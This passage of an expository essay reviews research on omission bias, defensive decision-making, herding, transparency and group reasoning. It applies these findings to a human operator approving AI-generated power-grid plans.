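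In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) replied with new data that showed the bias using methods they considered appropriate. They accepted that some people have the opposite bias, towards action. They also concluded that the effect depends largely on whether someone causes harm directly, and less on whether they act at all. If so, an operator who approves a plan for software to carry out may be less reluctant to act than one who operates the switches herself.

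Baron and Ritov's main defense is that a bias can do serious damage even if only a substantial minority of people have it. This is compatible with the majority that Connolly and Reb found, and it is especially relevant when several people must approve a plan. Suppose one person in five is too reluctant to act, roughly the share who favored inaction more often than action in the brain damage experiment. If three people must all approve, and their reluctance is independent, the chance that at least one is too reluctant is about half (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49).

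Studies of real parents have not settled the dispute. Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Jamison and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that the laboratory findings extend to real decisions, but the magazine's readers may not be typical parents. Sherman, Vallen and colleagues (2021) found that parents with a stronger omission bias trusted medical providers less and gave vaccination a lower priority. In both studies, parents may have judged harm from action to be worse than harm from inaction because they already distrusted vaccination.

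A reluctance to cause harm is not obviously a moral mistake. Ritov and Baron ask what the people affected would want. If acting will kill five people and not acting will kill ten, all drawn at random from the same population, everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if the chooser does nothing, so each of them would prefer her to act. Ritov and Baron reject her regret as a reason not to act, because putting her feelings above other people's lives would be a kind of selfishness. Philosophers who defend the distinction between doing harm and allowing it usually appeal to intuitions about particular cases. Ritov and Baron answer that this begs the question, because it assumes that the intuitions they doubt are correct.

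An approver has to take a position on this argument before she reads the plans, though she does not have to settle it. Refusing a plan that would save lives overall is a mistake if she considers a death caused by a plan no worse than a death it could have prevented, but it may be right if her aims include a rule against causing deaths.

### When doing nothing is harder to justify

Regret can also push people towards action. Feldman and colleagues describe experiments by Marcel Zeelenberg and others in which a loss had already occurred before the decision. People then expected the person in charge to act, and the usual pattern of more regret for action than for inaction weakened or reversed. SMU's *Flu vaccine rates may increase with acknowledging regret, study finds* describes a study of students at Southern Methodist University. Those who wrote about why they might regret skipping a flu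 shot were more likely to get one than those who only answered survey questions about regret or received no prompt.

Feldman and colleagues explain such results by what people consider normal. People usually regret departing from what their situation or role called for, and after a loss, carrying on as before can be such a departure. They should therefore regret a bad outcome less if their decision seemed justified, whether they acted or waited. But researchers need to establish what people consider normal before measuring regret. Otherwise they could explain either result afterwards by saying that people must have considered the less regretted choice normal.

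An approver's role may make inaction less attractive in the same way. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people in a position of responsibility leaned towards action. Handfield and colleagues cite research showing that people see Bob's failure to water plants as more of a cause of their death if he had promised to water them. The operator has undertaken to look after the grid, so she cannot easily disclaim responsibility for a failure to act. She therefore may not always prefer Plan C. She may refuse a good plan after a quiet year, when inaction is easy to defend, but approve a poor one a month after a serious blackout because she could not defend doing nothing.

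### Visible and invisible mistakes in drug approval

Officials who approve medicines can err by approving a harmful drug or by refusing a useful one. Suppose a disease will kill 10 in every 10,000 patients, and a drug would prevent all of those deaths but kill 4 other patients. If officials approve the drug, four families may be able to show that it killed someone. If they refuse it, ten people die of the disease, six more than if they had approved it. But those deaths look like any others from the disease, and the families may never hear of the drug. Even people who know about the refusal are likely to blame the disease.

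Thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries around 1960, is a well-known example of a visible mistake. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and doctors could trace them to the drug. American officials had held back approval, and their caution proved right. Wrongly refusing a drug rarely produces such clear evidence, because nobody can identify the patients it would have saved.

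Two polio vaccines allow a closer comparison of the two kinds of harm. Ritov and Baron explain that the Sabin vaccine occasionally causes polio, while the Salk vaccine sometimes fails to prevent it, and that Sabin was safer overall. When they wrote, people had successfully sued the maker of the Sabin vaccine, but nobody had sued the maker of Salk. Their students drew the same distinction, accepting about 7 deaths per 10,000 from a vaccine that sometimes failed but only 5.5 from one with fatal side effects.

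The law gave manufacturers a further reason for caution, because courts could hold them liable for a vaccine they made but not for one they decided not to make. In 1987, the only American maker of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus set aside 70% of the vaccine's price to cover legal claims. The vaccine caused permanent neurological injury in about one dose in 310,000, far less harm than whooping cough alone had once done. A drug regulator is more likely to face a hostile inquiry than a lawsuit, but companies and regulators both find it easier to identify the people a product has harmed than those who went without it.

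Refusals sometimes have visible victims. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS protested at the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, to demand faster access to experimental treatments. They knew which drugs they were waiting for and could speak for themselves. Patients with a less familiar disease, or people who will fall ill only years later, are much less likely to organize.

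The operator is in a similar position. If Plan A causes a blackout, the control room will have a record of when she approved it and which districts lost power. If she refuses it and the grid later fails in a way that A would have prevented, investigators will probably look first at the storm or the broken line. She can partly correct for this by writing down, before she decides, how much harm she expects each plan to prevent and to cause. Her reviewers would then see the harm that a refusal could allow, although they may still give less weight to an estimate of outages avoided than to a hospital that lost power.

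## The view that delay and defensible choice can be rational

An operator who refuses Plan A only because she dreads causing a blackout is making a mistake, judged by her original aims. Economists have asked when it is rational to wait or to choose the most defensible plan. Training an approver to recognise biases will not help if she is already calculating correctly.

### What a day's delay is worth

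Suppose Plan A has a 95% chance of gaining 100 and a 5% chance of losing 400, so its expected value is 75 (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400). Plan B has a 99% chance of gaining 60 and a 1% chance of losing 400, so its expected value is 55.4. Plan C gives 0. If the operator cares only about expected value and has to decide today, Plan A is best.

Suppose that tomorrow's forecast will show for certain whether A would fail. There is a 95% chance that she will learn A is safe and gain 100. Otherwise she will switch to B, which is worth 55.4 if the forecast has no bearing on it. Waiting is therefore worth 97.8 before subtracting any loss from the delay, which is 22.8 more than choosing now. Economists call this gain the option value of waiting, and she should wait if she would lose less than that by delaying a day. A more realistic forecast might predict 80% of the failures but also wrongly predict failure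 on 20% of the safe days. Waiting for that forecast would be worth 84.7, so she should wait only if she would lose less than 9.7 by delaying a day.

The gain from waiting depends on whether the forecast could change her choice. If she would approve A whatever she learned, she gains nothing by waiting. This is why paying to postpone the Hawaiian holiday looked irrational for students who would have bought it after either exam result. The gain also depends on how hard A is to undo, since an operator who can start A today and easily stop it tomorrow loses little by approving it now.

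The same reasoning applies when she asks for a fourth plan. Another request is worthwhile if the expected improvement on A outweighs the time and expense of asking. An AI system that writes a plan in minutes requires very little of either, so even a fully rational approver of AI plans should search for longer than someone who has to commission each plan from engineers.

### What the menu can reveal

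A person may reasonably change her choice when an option is added if she learns something new from it. Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, argues that this happens in ordinary shopping. A shopper may not know how good a camera she needs, but believe that her needs are about average. Since shops stock what people buy, she can infer something about other people's needs from the range on the shelf, and the middle model is a sensible guess. Kamenica identifies conditions in which shoppers who draw such inferences correctly will still show the compromise effect, and conditions in which they will show choice overload, where a larger range puts people off buying.

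There is some evidence that people reason this way. *The Role of Inference in Context Effects* (1997) measured where people thought the available products stood on price and quality, then calculated how much those beliefs alone should have changed their choices. Inference accounted for two thirds of the average context effect. Bertini and Wathieu found in three experiments and one natural experiment that people would pay more for high-quality products, and less for low-quality ones, when there were many alternatives. They argue that people take a large selection as a sign that other buyers care about the differences between products.

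Inference from the range of options leaves a third of the effect in the 1997 experiment unexplained, and it cannot easily explain why people moved towards the middle Minolta camera even though they had already seen the full range. It is also a poor guide to plans written by AI. A shop's range reflects what customers have paid for, whereas a language model can add an extreme Plan D without any evidence that a grid somewhere needs it. The range would be more informative if developers had trained the model on plans that earlier approvers accepted, but it would then reflect what those approvers were willing to sign, which may be the plans they found easiest to defend.

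### Not having a preference yet

A forecast may not help an operator in decision conflict between plans A and B. Economists would call her preferences incomplete, which is different from indifference. If she were indifferent, raising A's gain from 100 to 101 would make her prefer A, but if she cannot compare a larger benefit with a greater risk, one more unit probably won't help. Her preferences can still be consistent, since she may be sure that both plans are better than plan C and never contradict herself when she does have a preference.

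Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, tested whether people choose more consistently when they are free to put a choice off. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, participants were shown every set of two or more headsets that could be made from five with similar prices but different features. One group had to choose from all 26 sets, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each participant made a final choice from one randomly selected set, and one in four received the headset. Winners who had deferred paid £1 in one experiment and 50p in the other, while those who switched from an earlier choice paid £4 or £6.

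Costa-Gomes and colleagues counted people as consistent if a single ranking of the headsets could explain all their choices, ignoring deferrals. By this measure, 57% of the 128 people who had to choose were consistent, compared with 71% of the 154 who could defer. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two experiments. A third experiment, with lotteries, found no significant overall difference.

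Much of the 14-point gap may be an artefact, because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues adjusted for this by calculating how often people choosing at random from the same sets would have looked consistent, then subtracting that rate from each group's figure. The rate was close to zero for the group that had to choose and about 10% for the group that could defer, so the adjusted figures are 57% and 61%.

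The freedom to defer seems to affect consistency more among indecisive people. Among the third of participants who scored highest on an indecisiveness questionnaire, 47% were consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer. The figures for the most decisive third were 70% and 72%. The correction for fewer choices would probably narrow the 31-point gap among indecisive people, but it is unlikely to close it.

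About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once. One of them chose headset V from one set of three and headset Z from another, but deferred when V and Z appeared together. A model of incomplete preferences fitted more than 80% of those who deferred better than value maximisation did. The test is undemanding, however, because every deferral counts as an error under value maximisation.

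Other results suggest that incomplete preferences do not explain all the deferrals. In the first experiment, 58 people deferred when only one headset was on offer, roughly two in five of those who could defer and had understood the instructions. They had nothing to compare and deferring could only cost them money, so some of them evidently deferred for a reason unrelated to hard tradeoffs. The analysis excludes these 58 people, but the main results were the same with them included.

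Having to choose may also help people learn what they want. In the group that could not defer, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new set, while the group that could defer showed no clear improvement. If so, an operator who sends plans back whenever she is unsure may take longer to learn how much risk she would accept for a given benefit. Incomplete preferences are also no reason for her to leave the grid alone indefinitely. If she ranks both A and B above C, and more time won't help her compare them, she would do better to choose between A and B by coin toss than to end up with C.

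### Why managers copy one another

In models of career concerns, people care about how others judge their ability as well as how their decisions turn out. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers may therefore copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. Copying is rational for a manager who wants a good reputation with employers, but wasteful for society.

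In the model, two managers decide in turn whether to make the same investment. Each is either smart or dumb and does not know which. Each privately receives a good or bad signal, which is informative about the investment's prospects if the manager is smart and noise if the manager is dumb. The second manager also sees the first one's choice. Employers later see both choices and the result, and revise their opinion of each manager's ability. The managers care only about that opinion.

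Suppose the first manager invests, which reveals that his signal was good, and the second then receives a bad signal. The two signals cancel out, leaving the second manager with the original odds of success. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to receive the same signal, even when it is wrong, whereas dumb managers err independently. Two managers who disagree therefore look less able than two who agree. The second manager invests because employers will judge him less harshly for a mistake that someone else also made.

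Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers will copy one another even if smart managers' signals are independent. Invented numbers make their point clearer. An investment has a 60% chance of success, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing 2 if it fails. Half of managers are smart and have signals that are right 90% of the time, while the others' signals are right 50% of the time. A second manager who has a bad signal but sees the first one invest puts the chance of success back at 60%. His investors would want him to refuse, because the expected value is −0.2 (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2). But employers judge him on whether his decision proves correct, and investing will prove correct 60% of the time, so he invests. He would also have invested after a good signal, so employers learn nothing about his ability from his decision.

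Scharfstein and Stein had reached a different conclusion because they assumed that a manager's signal, on its own, carries no information about his ability. In a symmetric case like this one, that assumption holds only if the initial chance of success is exactly 50%.

A grid operator might approve Plan B because three neighboring operators have approved similar plans. She may be protecting her reputation, or she may have reasonably inferred that those operators knew something she did not. Devenow and Welch (1996) describe both motives in their review of herding research, and an observer could not tell from her choice alone which one she had.

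### When reviewers can see the choice

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) asked whether an employer should want to see an expert's actions or only the results. His numerical example can be illustrated with a fund manager who must invest in either technology or utilities, exactly one of which will do well, with equal probability. Half of managers are good. They always recognise a technology year but do no better than chance in a utilities year. Bad managers are guessing in both kinds of year.

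If the investor could rely on managers to follow their own signals, she would judge a manager by what he chose and which sector did well. The table shows the probability she would then assign to his being good.

| Manager's choice | Technology did well | Utilities did well |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 67% | 50% |
| Utilities | 0% | 50% |

Choosing technology improves the manager's reputation in a technology year and makes no difference to it in a utilities year. A manager will therefore choose technology even if his signal favors utilities. The investor knows this, so she cannot rely on managers to follow their signals. In the outcome Prat describes, every manager makes the same choice regardless of his signal. That choice is right half the time, and the investor cannot tell good managers from bad ones.

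If the investor sees only the fund's return, a manager can improve his reputation only by being right, and he is most likely to be right if he follows his signal. Managers then succeed five times in eight, averaged across good and bad ones. After a good return, the probability that the investor's manager is good rises from 50% to 60%.

Employers can still benefit from seeing what experts do. The problem in the example arises because one choice is a much better sign of ability than the other. If good managers mistook a utilities year for a technology year no more than a quarter of the time, they would follow their signals even with the investor watching, and she would learn more about them by watching. Grid reviewers could create the same problem if they believed that skilled operators differ from others mainly in spotting hidden dangers. Refusing a plan would then make an operator look skilled,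 and she might refuse plans she had no real doubts about.

Experts conform less when reviewers can see the consequences of a decision, because an expert who ignores her own information is more likely to fail. Experts are therefore most tempted to conform when reviewers see the decision immediately but its results take years, as in Prat's example of a health system reform. He notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until officials have implemented it. An organisation could similarly have an operator record her reasons before she decides, but keep the record from her reviewers until the results are known.

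Prat's field evidence is only suggestive. American pension funds performed worse than mutual funds even though professional investors watched them more closely and discussed strategy with the managers, but the two kinds of fund may differ in other ways. His model also assumes that an employer who sees the choice and the result can work out which choice would have been right. An inquiry can rarely do this for a refused plan, because nobody knows what would have happened if the plan had been adopted.

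*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, a later paper, models committees in which being watched can make members stubborn rather than conformist. Members who vote in secret follow the evidence that the whole group has pooled. When outsiders can see both the discussion and the votes, each member votes for what her own information first suggested, and less able members do so even if they now believe it was wrong. These members stick to their first view because they want to look able, which is also why Prat's experts conform when watched.

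### The three plans with a penalty for failure

The invented figures for the three plans show how large a penalty would change a rational operator's choice. Suppose she receives a tenth of the expected value of the plan she chooses, and loses an amount K if a plan she approved fails. K might stand for a lost promotion or a hostile inquiry. Plan A is then worth 7.5 − 0.05K to her, Plan B is worth 5.54 − 0.01K, and Plan C is worth nothing.

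She prefers A to B when 7.5 − 0.05K is greater than 5.54 − 0.01K, that is, when K is below 49 (1.96 ÷ 0.04). She prefers B to C when K is below 554 (5.54 ÷ 0.01).

| Penalty K | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.50 | 5.54 | 0 | A |
| 40 | 5.50 | 5.14 | 0 | A |
| 100 | 2.50 | 4.54 | 0 | B |
| 500 | −17.50 | 0.54 | 0 | B |
| 600 | −22.50 | −0.46 | 0 | C |

She bears a tenth of the loss, so a failure already costs her 40, and a penalty of 49 slightly more than doubles what she has at stake. That is enough to make her give up Plan A, and the organisation loses an expected 19.6 as a result. Increasing the penalty from 50 to 550 does not change her choice again. Managers who respond to each failure with more blame might therefore conclude that blame does no harm, until approvers suddenly stop approving anything and the organisation loses the whole 75.

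The operator moves to C only because refusing a plan carries no penalty for her. If refusing also carried a 1% chance of losing K, Plan B would be worth 5.54 more to her than Plan C, however large K was. Reviewers who held people responsible for harmful refusals could therefore keep her from choosing C. They would not persuade her to return to A, because A would still be five times as likely as B to bring the penalty. To do that, they would have to penalise her less for the failure and more for deciding carelessly. Researchers have tested this approach in the laboratory.

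On this account, the operator knows that Plan A is best and chooses Plan B anyway. On the reason-based view, she may sincerely believe that B is better because she has found a good argument for it. She chooses the same plan either way, so an outsider could not distinguish the two explanations by her choice alone, but might be able to by interviewing her confidentially.

### Defensive decisions in public offices and on the football field

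Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration about defensive decisions, which they defined as passing over the best option for the organisation in favour of one that protects the manager from possible consequences. The managers said that, on average, 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had been at least partly defensive. Eighty per cent reported at least one such decision, and 17% said that half or more were defensive.

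These figures could be too low, since people may not admit to putting themselves first. Senior managers also had to pass the invitation down to their subordinates, and those who feared the answers may not have done so. The figures could also be too high. Managers read in the questionnaire that such decisions are frequent, which makes them easier to admit to, and any decision with "a defensive component" counted, a looser test than choosing the second-best option.

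Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams tried to learn from failures instead of looking for someone to blame (correlation −0.31). *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck et al., 2025) followed this up with an experiment in which 315 managers responded to imagined situations. Managers made more defensive decisions when people could not safely admit mistakes and the leader was not authentic, but an authentic leader was enough to offset the lack of safety. The study gives a first estimate of 10.8% of annual revenue for the opportunities the organisation missed.

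The German managers' examples only partly fit the calculation with K. The most common motive, in 35% of the examples, was avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and another 19% involved pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague despite expecting that person to harm the team, and another appointed an internal candidate over a better-qualified outsider because superiors wanted it. These managers were avoiding trouble that the better choice would have caused even if it had succeeded. An operator may likewise reject Plan A because her supervisor dislikes it, however small its chance of failure.

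Self-protection can also lead people to act. Artinger and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of American doctors admitted to practices such as ordering scans, antibiotics or surgery that their patients did not need. A doctor is easier to blame for a missed tumor than for an unnecessary scan. Public officials often risk more by acting, and in *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis describe officials who do nothing, or choose something less useful to the public, because they fear personal losses.

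Surveys rely on managers' own opinions of which option was best, but in American football an outsider can estimate it. A team has four attempts to advance ten yards. On the fourth, the coach can try for the remaining distance or play safe by kicking. If the attempt fails, the opponents take over where the play ended, and everyone knows who made the decision. In 2006, the economist David Romer published estimates of which choice gave professional teams the better chance of winning. When the estimates favored an attempt, teams kicked about nine times in ten.

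Coaches now make the attempt much more often. The increase has been especially large since the late 2010s, when more teams were employing analysts and broadcasters were showing such estimates during games. A coach whose attempt fails can now cite a calculation that viewers may have seen for themselves, so he probably risks less blame than before. But the change is just as easy to explain if coaches had misjudged the odds and then learned better. The football evidence therefore shows that experts under intense scrutiny made poor choices for years, but not that they did so to protect themselves.

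### Choices that nobody judges

The reputation argument explains little about choices that nobody else will see. Simonson's student participants showed the attraction effect even when their choices were confidential and K was close to zero. Fear of blame cannot explain that result, though inferences from the menu might explain some of it.

The headset experiments raise a similar difficulty for the argument about waiting. Nobody was going to judge the participants' taste in headsets, and in the second experiment they could learn nothing more about the products, yet they deferred about as often as in the first. Paying 50p to defer could still make sense for someone who thought she had at least a one in twelve chance of changing her mind, since switching later would cost £6. But she would have to expect her preference to become clearer just from thinking about it, and the people who could defer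 did not become noticeably more consistent as they went along. Whether conflict between the options made them defer is a separate, disputed question.

A defender of the rational view could reply that people imagine a judge even when they are alone, or that they keep habits they learned under supervision. Both replies are plausible, but they make the theory hard to test, because it can explain any preference for Plan B by assuming that K is between 49 and 554. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the penalty separately. They could ask approvers in advance what they expect to happen to them after a failure, then check whether those who expect the worst are the ones who choose B, and whether they return to A when their choices are confidential.

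## The view that having to justify a choice improves it

Keeping the operator's choice confidential would protect her from blame, but she would no longer have to explain it, and having to explain a choice might improve it. While working out what to say, she could notice a weakness in the plan she first liked. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber only partly agree. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011) and their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that people reason poorly when they prepare a justification alone and much better when they judge other people's justifications.

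### Reasons as a means of persuasion

Most psychologists have seen reasoning as a way to improve one's own beliefs and decisions. Mercier and Sperber think it evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge their arguments. They accept that it has other uses, but think it is less suited to those.

Their argument starts with the risks of communication. Listeners learn much from others, but speakers sometimes gain by misleading them. A listener who believed only people she trusted would be hard to fool, but she would also reject much that was true. A speaker she does not trust can still convince her with an argument she can check for herself. He starts from something she already believes and shows that accepting it while rejecting his conclusion would be inconsistent.

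Speakers and listeners therefore need different standards. A speaker wants to support his own side, so he looks for arguments in its favor and neglects those against it. He can also start with the first passable argument he thinks of, since his listener will object if it is weak and he can then offer a better one. A listener has to be more careful, because accepting a weak argument may lead her to believe something false. As Mercier and Sperber told Prosocial World (2018), people in groups still produce reasons in a biased and lazy way, and groups succeed because their members evaluate one another's reasons more objectively.

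The theory predicts that an operator who reads the plans by herself before approving one will mostly collect arguments for the plan she already prefers or, if she has no clear preference, lean towards whichever plan is easiest to argue for. It also predicts that a group of operators who disagree and argue will do better than its members would alone, because each will look for flaws in the others' arguments. Mercier and Sperber add that better decisions tend to be easier to justify, so the lone operator will usually choose well too, except when the worse plan is easier to defend.

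### Justifying a choice alone

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested the contrast by getting people to judge their own arguments without knowing it. They asked 237 Americans to solve five short logic problems online, each with five possible answers, and to explain each choice. Participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their answer and an argument for a different one, and could change their minds. The researchers had written these arguments but attributed them to other participants. On one problem, however, they secretly presented the participant's own argument as someone else's and labelled an answer the participant had not given as the participant's own.

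About half the participants (47%) did not notice that the argument presented as a stranger's was their own. Of these, 56% rejected the argument, which they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers, so they were not simply dismissing whatever they thought a stranger had written. A second experiment with 174 people found similar rejection rates of 58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones.

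The second experiment also measured the effect of writing a reason by itself. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote a justification and could revise the answer as they did so. On the problem that the researchers later switched, 63% were right before writing a justification and 57% afterwards. People in that group changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An operator who writes up her reasons on her own may likewise do little more than defend her first impression.

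Discover's article of the same name raised a doubt about the people the researchers kept in the analysis. The researchers had left out everyone who reported noticing the switch, and those people tended to be better at the problems. The rest may not have paid much attention to the problems or to their own answers. The switch also made the task easier, because people had first chosen among five answers but afterwards mostly chose between two, one of which was always correct. Guessing would have produced 50% correct answers. People got 62% right in one experiment and 64% in the other, so they did distinguish good arguments from bad ones, though less sharply than the rejection rates suggest.

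Timothy Wilson and his colleagues found that giving reasons can make choices worse. In a 1991 experiment, Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams agreed fairly well with the experts' (an average correlation of 0.55), but those of students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed at all (0.11). Experts' taste is a questionable standard for what a student should enjoy, a problem that a 1993 experiment avoided by letting students choose a poster to take home. Only 5% of those who gave no reasons chose a humorous poster over an art print, compared with 36% of those who had listed reasons. A few weeks later, the students who had listed reasons were less satisfied with their posters. Wilson attributes this to people giving too much weight to whatever they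 can easily put into words.

These results count against the view that justification improves a choice, but Mercier and Sperber would predict them for someone who reasons alone. Other researchers have found similar effects, including one that doesn't depend on taste. People who gave reasons became worse at predicting the results of basketball games. However, John McMackin and Paul Slovic reported in 2000 that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement but better at estimating quantities such as the length of a river. Comparing the costs and risks of grid plans is probably more like estimating a river's length. Having to justify her choice may still be a disadvantage for the operator if her experience makes her uneasy about a plan and she can't say why.

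Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues made the bolder claim that people chose better among flats and cars when a distracting task kept them from thinking about the options. Mercier and Sperber note that others had trouble replicating this result, and that a 2008 meta-analysis found no overall advantage for distraction. A larger replication in 2015 found none either. The 2008 analysis also found no significant advantage for a few minutes of deliberate thought over choosing immediately, which counts against the view that reflection alone helps.

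The kind of reasons an approver writes down may matter more than whether she writes any. Mercier and Sperber describe an experiment by Asher Koriat and colleagues in which people answered general knowledge questions and then gave reasons. Those who gave reasons for their answers were as overconfident as those who gave none, presumably because people look for supporting reasons anyway. Those who had to give reasons against their answers were much less overconfident. This suggests that a supervisor would do better to ask the operator for reasons against Plan B than for more reasons in its favor.

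### Arguing in groups

The best-known evidence that groups reason well comes from the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 4. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

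Only about 10% of people solve the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, alone. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 70% to 80% of small groups solved it, although there were only 20 groups. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) lists two later studies with smaller gains, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%. The improvement therefore replicates, but the 1998 figures may be too high.

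Part of the gain comes from having more people attempt the problem. If each of five people has a 9% chance of solving it, there is a 38% chance that at least one of them will (1 − 0.91⁵). A group that always adopted a member's correct answer would therefore succeed 38% of the time, even if discussion never produced a new idea. Success rates of 70% or more suggest that some groups also put together an answer that none of their members had found.

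The person with the right answer might win over the others by explaining it or just by sounding sure. To separate these effects, Trouche, Sander and Mercier first removed the speaker (*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, 2014). They gave students in Paris three short mathematical puzzles, then a printed argument supposedly written by another participant. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one changed their minds in 45% of cases (18 of 40). Students who had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one never did (0 of 35).

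A larger experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her. Most people say they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. One printed argument persuaded 39% of the 166 people who had given this wrong answer and none of the 19 who had been right. People who had been more confident in their reasons were more likely to change their minds (46%) than those who had been less confident (30%). When the researchers altered the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked, it persuaded one person in 26.

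An operator makes a similar mistake when she waits for a forecast that could not change her choice. A colleague could point this out by going through the possible forecasts with her.

Trouche and colleagues then had Swiss students solve the same puzzle alone and afterwards in groups of three to five. The share who answered correctly rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 of the 22 groups, at least one member had been right beforehand, and all 11 adopted the correct answer, though in four of them the most confident member had been wrong. Three more groups found it even though every member had started with the same mistake. The researchers had excluded one group that dropped a member's correct answer after arguing, defensibly, that "married" and "not married" might not cover widowers or people in civil unions.

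Confidence mattered more in other cases. Among French ten-year-olds, the child who was right usually persuaded the group on two problems, but on a third, about a stamp collector's profits, only 8 of 13 groups adopted a correct answer a member had already found. Trouche and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, but so did 7 of 12 pairs when it was wrong.

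Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the right answer to a puzzle spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. Yet Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, taught people the Wason task just as well through competitive auctions, where participants did not share a goal. They credit the pooling of information and feedback on what people's choices earned them. An approver of grid plans seldom gets such prompt feedback, so she probably depends more on argument.

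Massolo and colleagues found that groups did worse than individuals at judging invalid arguments with conclusions that seemed true. They asked 239 Argentinian students, half of them in groups, whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed logically. Groups did better on valid arguments, including those with conclusions that seemed false. One of the invalid arguments said that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. Of two such arguments, people working alone judged an average of 1.22 correctly and groups 0.99. The difference is less certain than the published test implies, because the researchers counted every group member separately although the members had agreed on one answer. It still suggests a risk for approvers, since colleagues who all believe that Plan B is safe may accept a poor argument for it.

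People seem to expect little from discussion. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people in six studies to predict how individuals and groups would do on the Wason task, and most, including specialists, underestimated how much better the groups would do. Mercier and Sperber (2019) suggest that people are good at arguing but bad at thinking about argument in the abstract. If so, organisations may be giving lone approvers decisions that a small group would make better.

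### When a group agrees too soon

Experiments on hidden profiles provide some of the strongest evidence against group decisions. In a hidden profile, every group member knows the facts that favor a worse option, but the facts that favor the best option are divided among them. Suppose three reviewers all know the same two advantages of Plan B, and each also knows a different advantage of Plan A. Each reviewer counts two advantages for B and only one for A. Together they know three advantages of A, but they will discover this only if they each mention the one the others don't know.

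Groups usually fail to pool information that is scattered among their members. Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first experiment on this in 1985, with groups of four students who chose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided it up so that the best candidate looked worse to each member, fewer than a quarter did. In 2012, Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies and found that groups were about eight times less likely to find the best option when its advantages were scattered. The groups spent most of their discussions on what everyone already knew.

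Many of these groups had little to argue about, because their members had all arrived with the same wrong preference. That the groups chose badly despite having reasons to exchange is therefore weaker evidence against Mercier and Sperber than it seems. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement improves group choices by giving 135 groups of three a hidden profile about job candidates. Groups whose members began with the same wrong choice hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began divided found the best candidate more often, even when no member had started with the right choice, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively.

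Group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme version of their shared view after discussing it, also depends on early agreement. Researchers have found it many times since the 1960s. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, groups of liberals from Boulder and groups of conservatives from Colorado Springs discussed climate change and other political questions, and most groups moved further from the other side. Critics of the argumentative theory cited polarisation as evidence that groups reason badly, but Mercier and Sperber reply that their theory predicts it. They say that members of a like-minded group offer arguments for their shared view, nobody has a motive to find the flaws, and everyone leaves with more reasons to hold it. When members disagree at the start, they say, discussion often brings them closer together.

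This answer is convincing, but it makes the theory less useful to an organisation that cannot count on its approvers to disagree. Approvers with the same training who read the same AI-written summary will often prefer the same plan and have few different facts to share. A supervisor could choose approvers who disagree and give each of them different material. She should ask for their first choices in private, because people tend to defend an opinion more strongly once they have stated it publicly.

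### Objections to the theory

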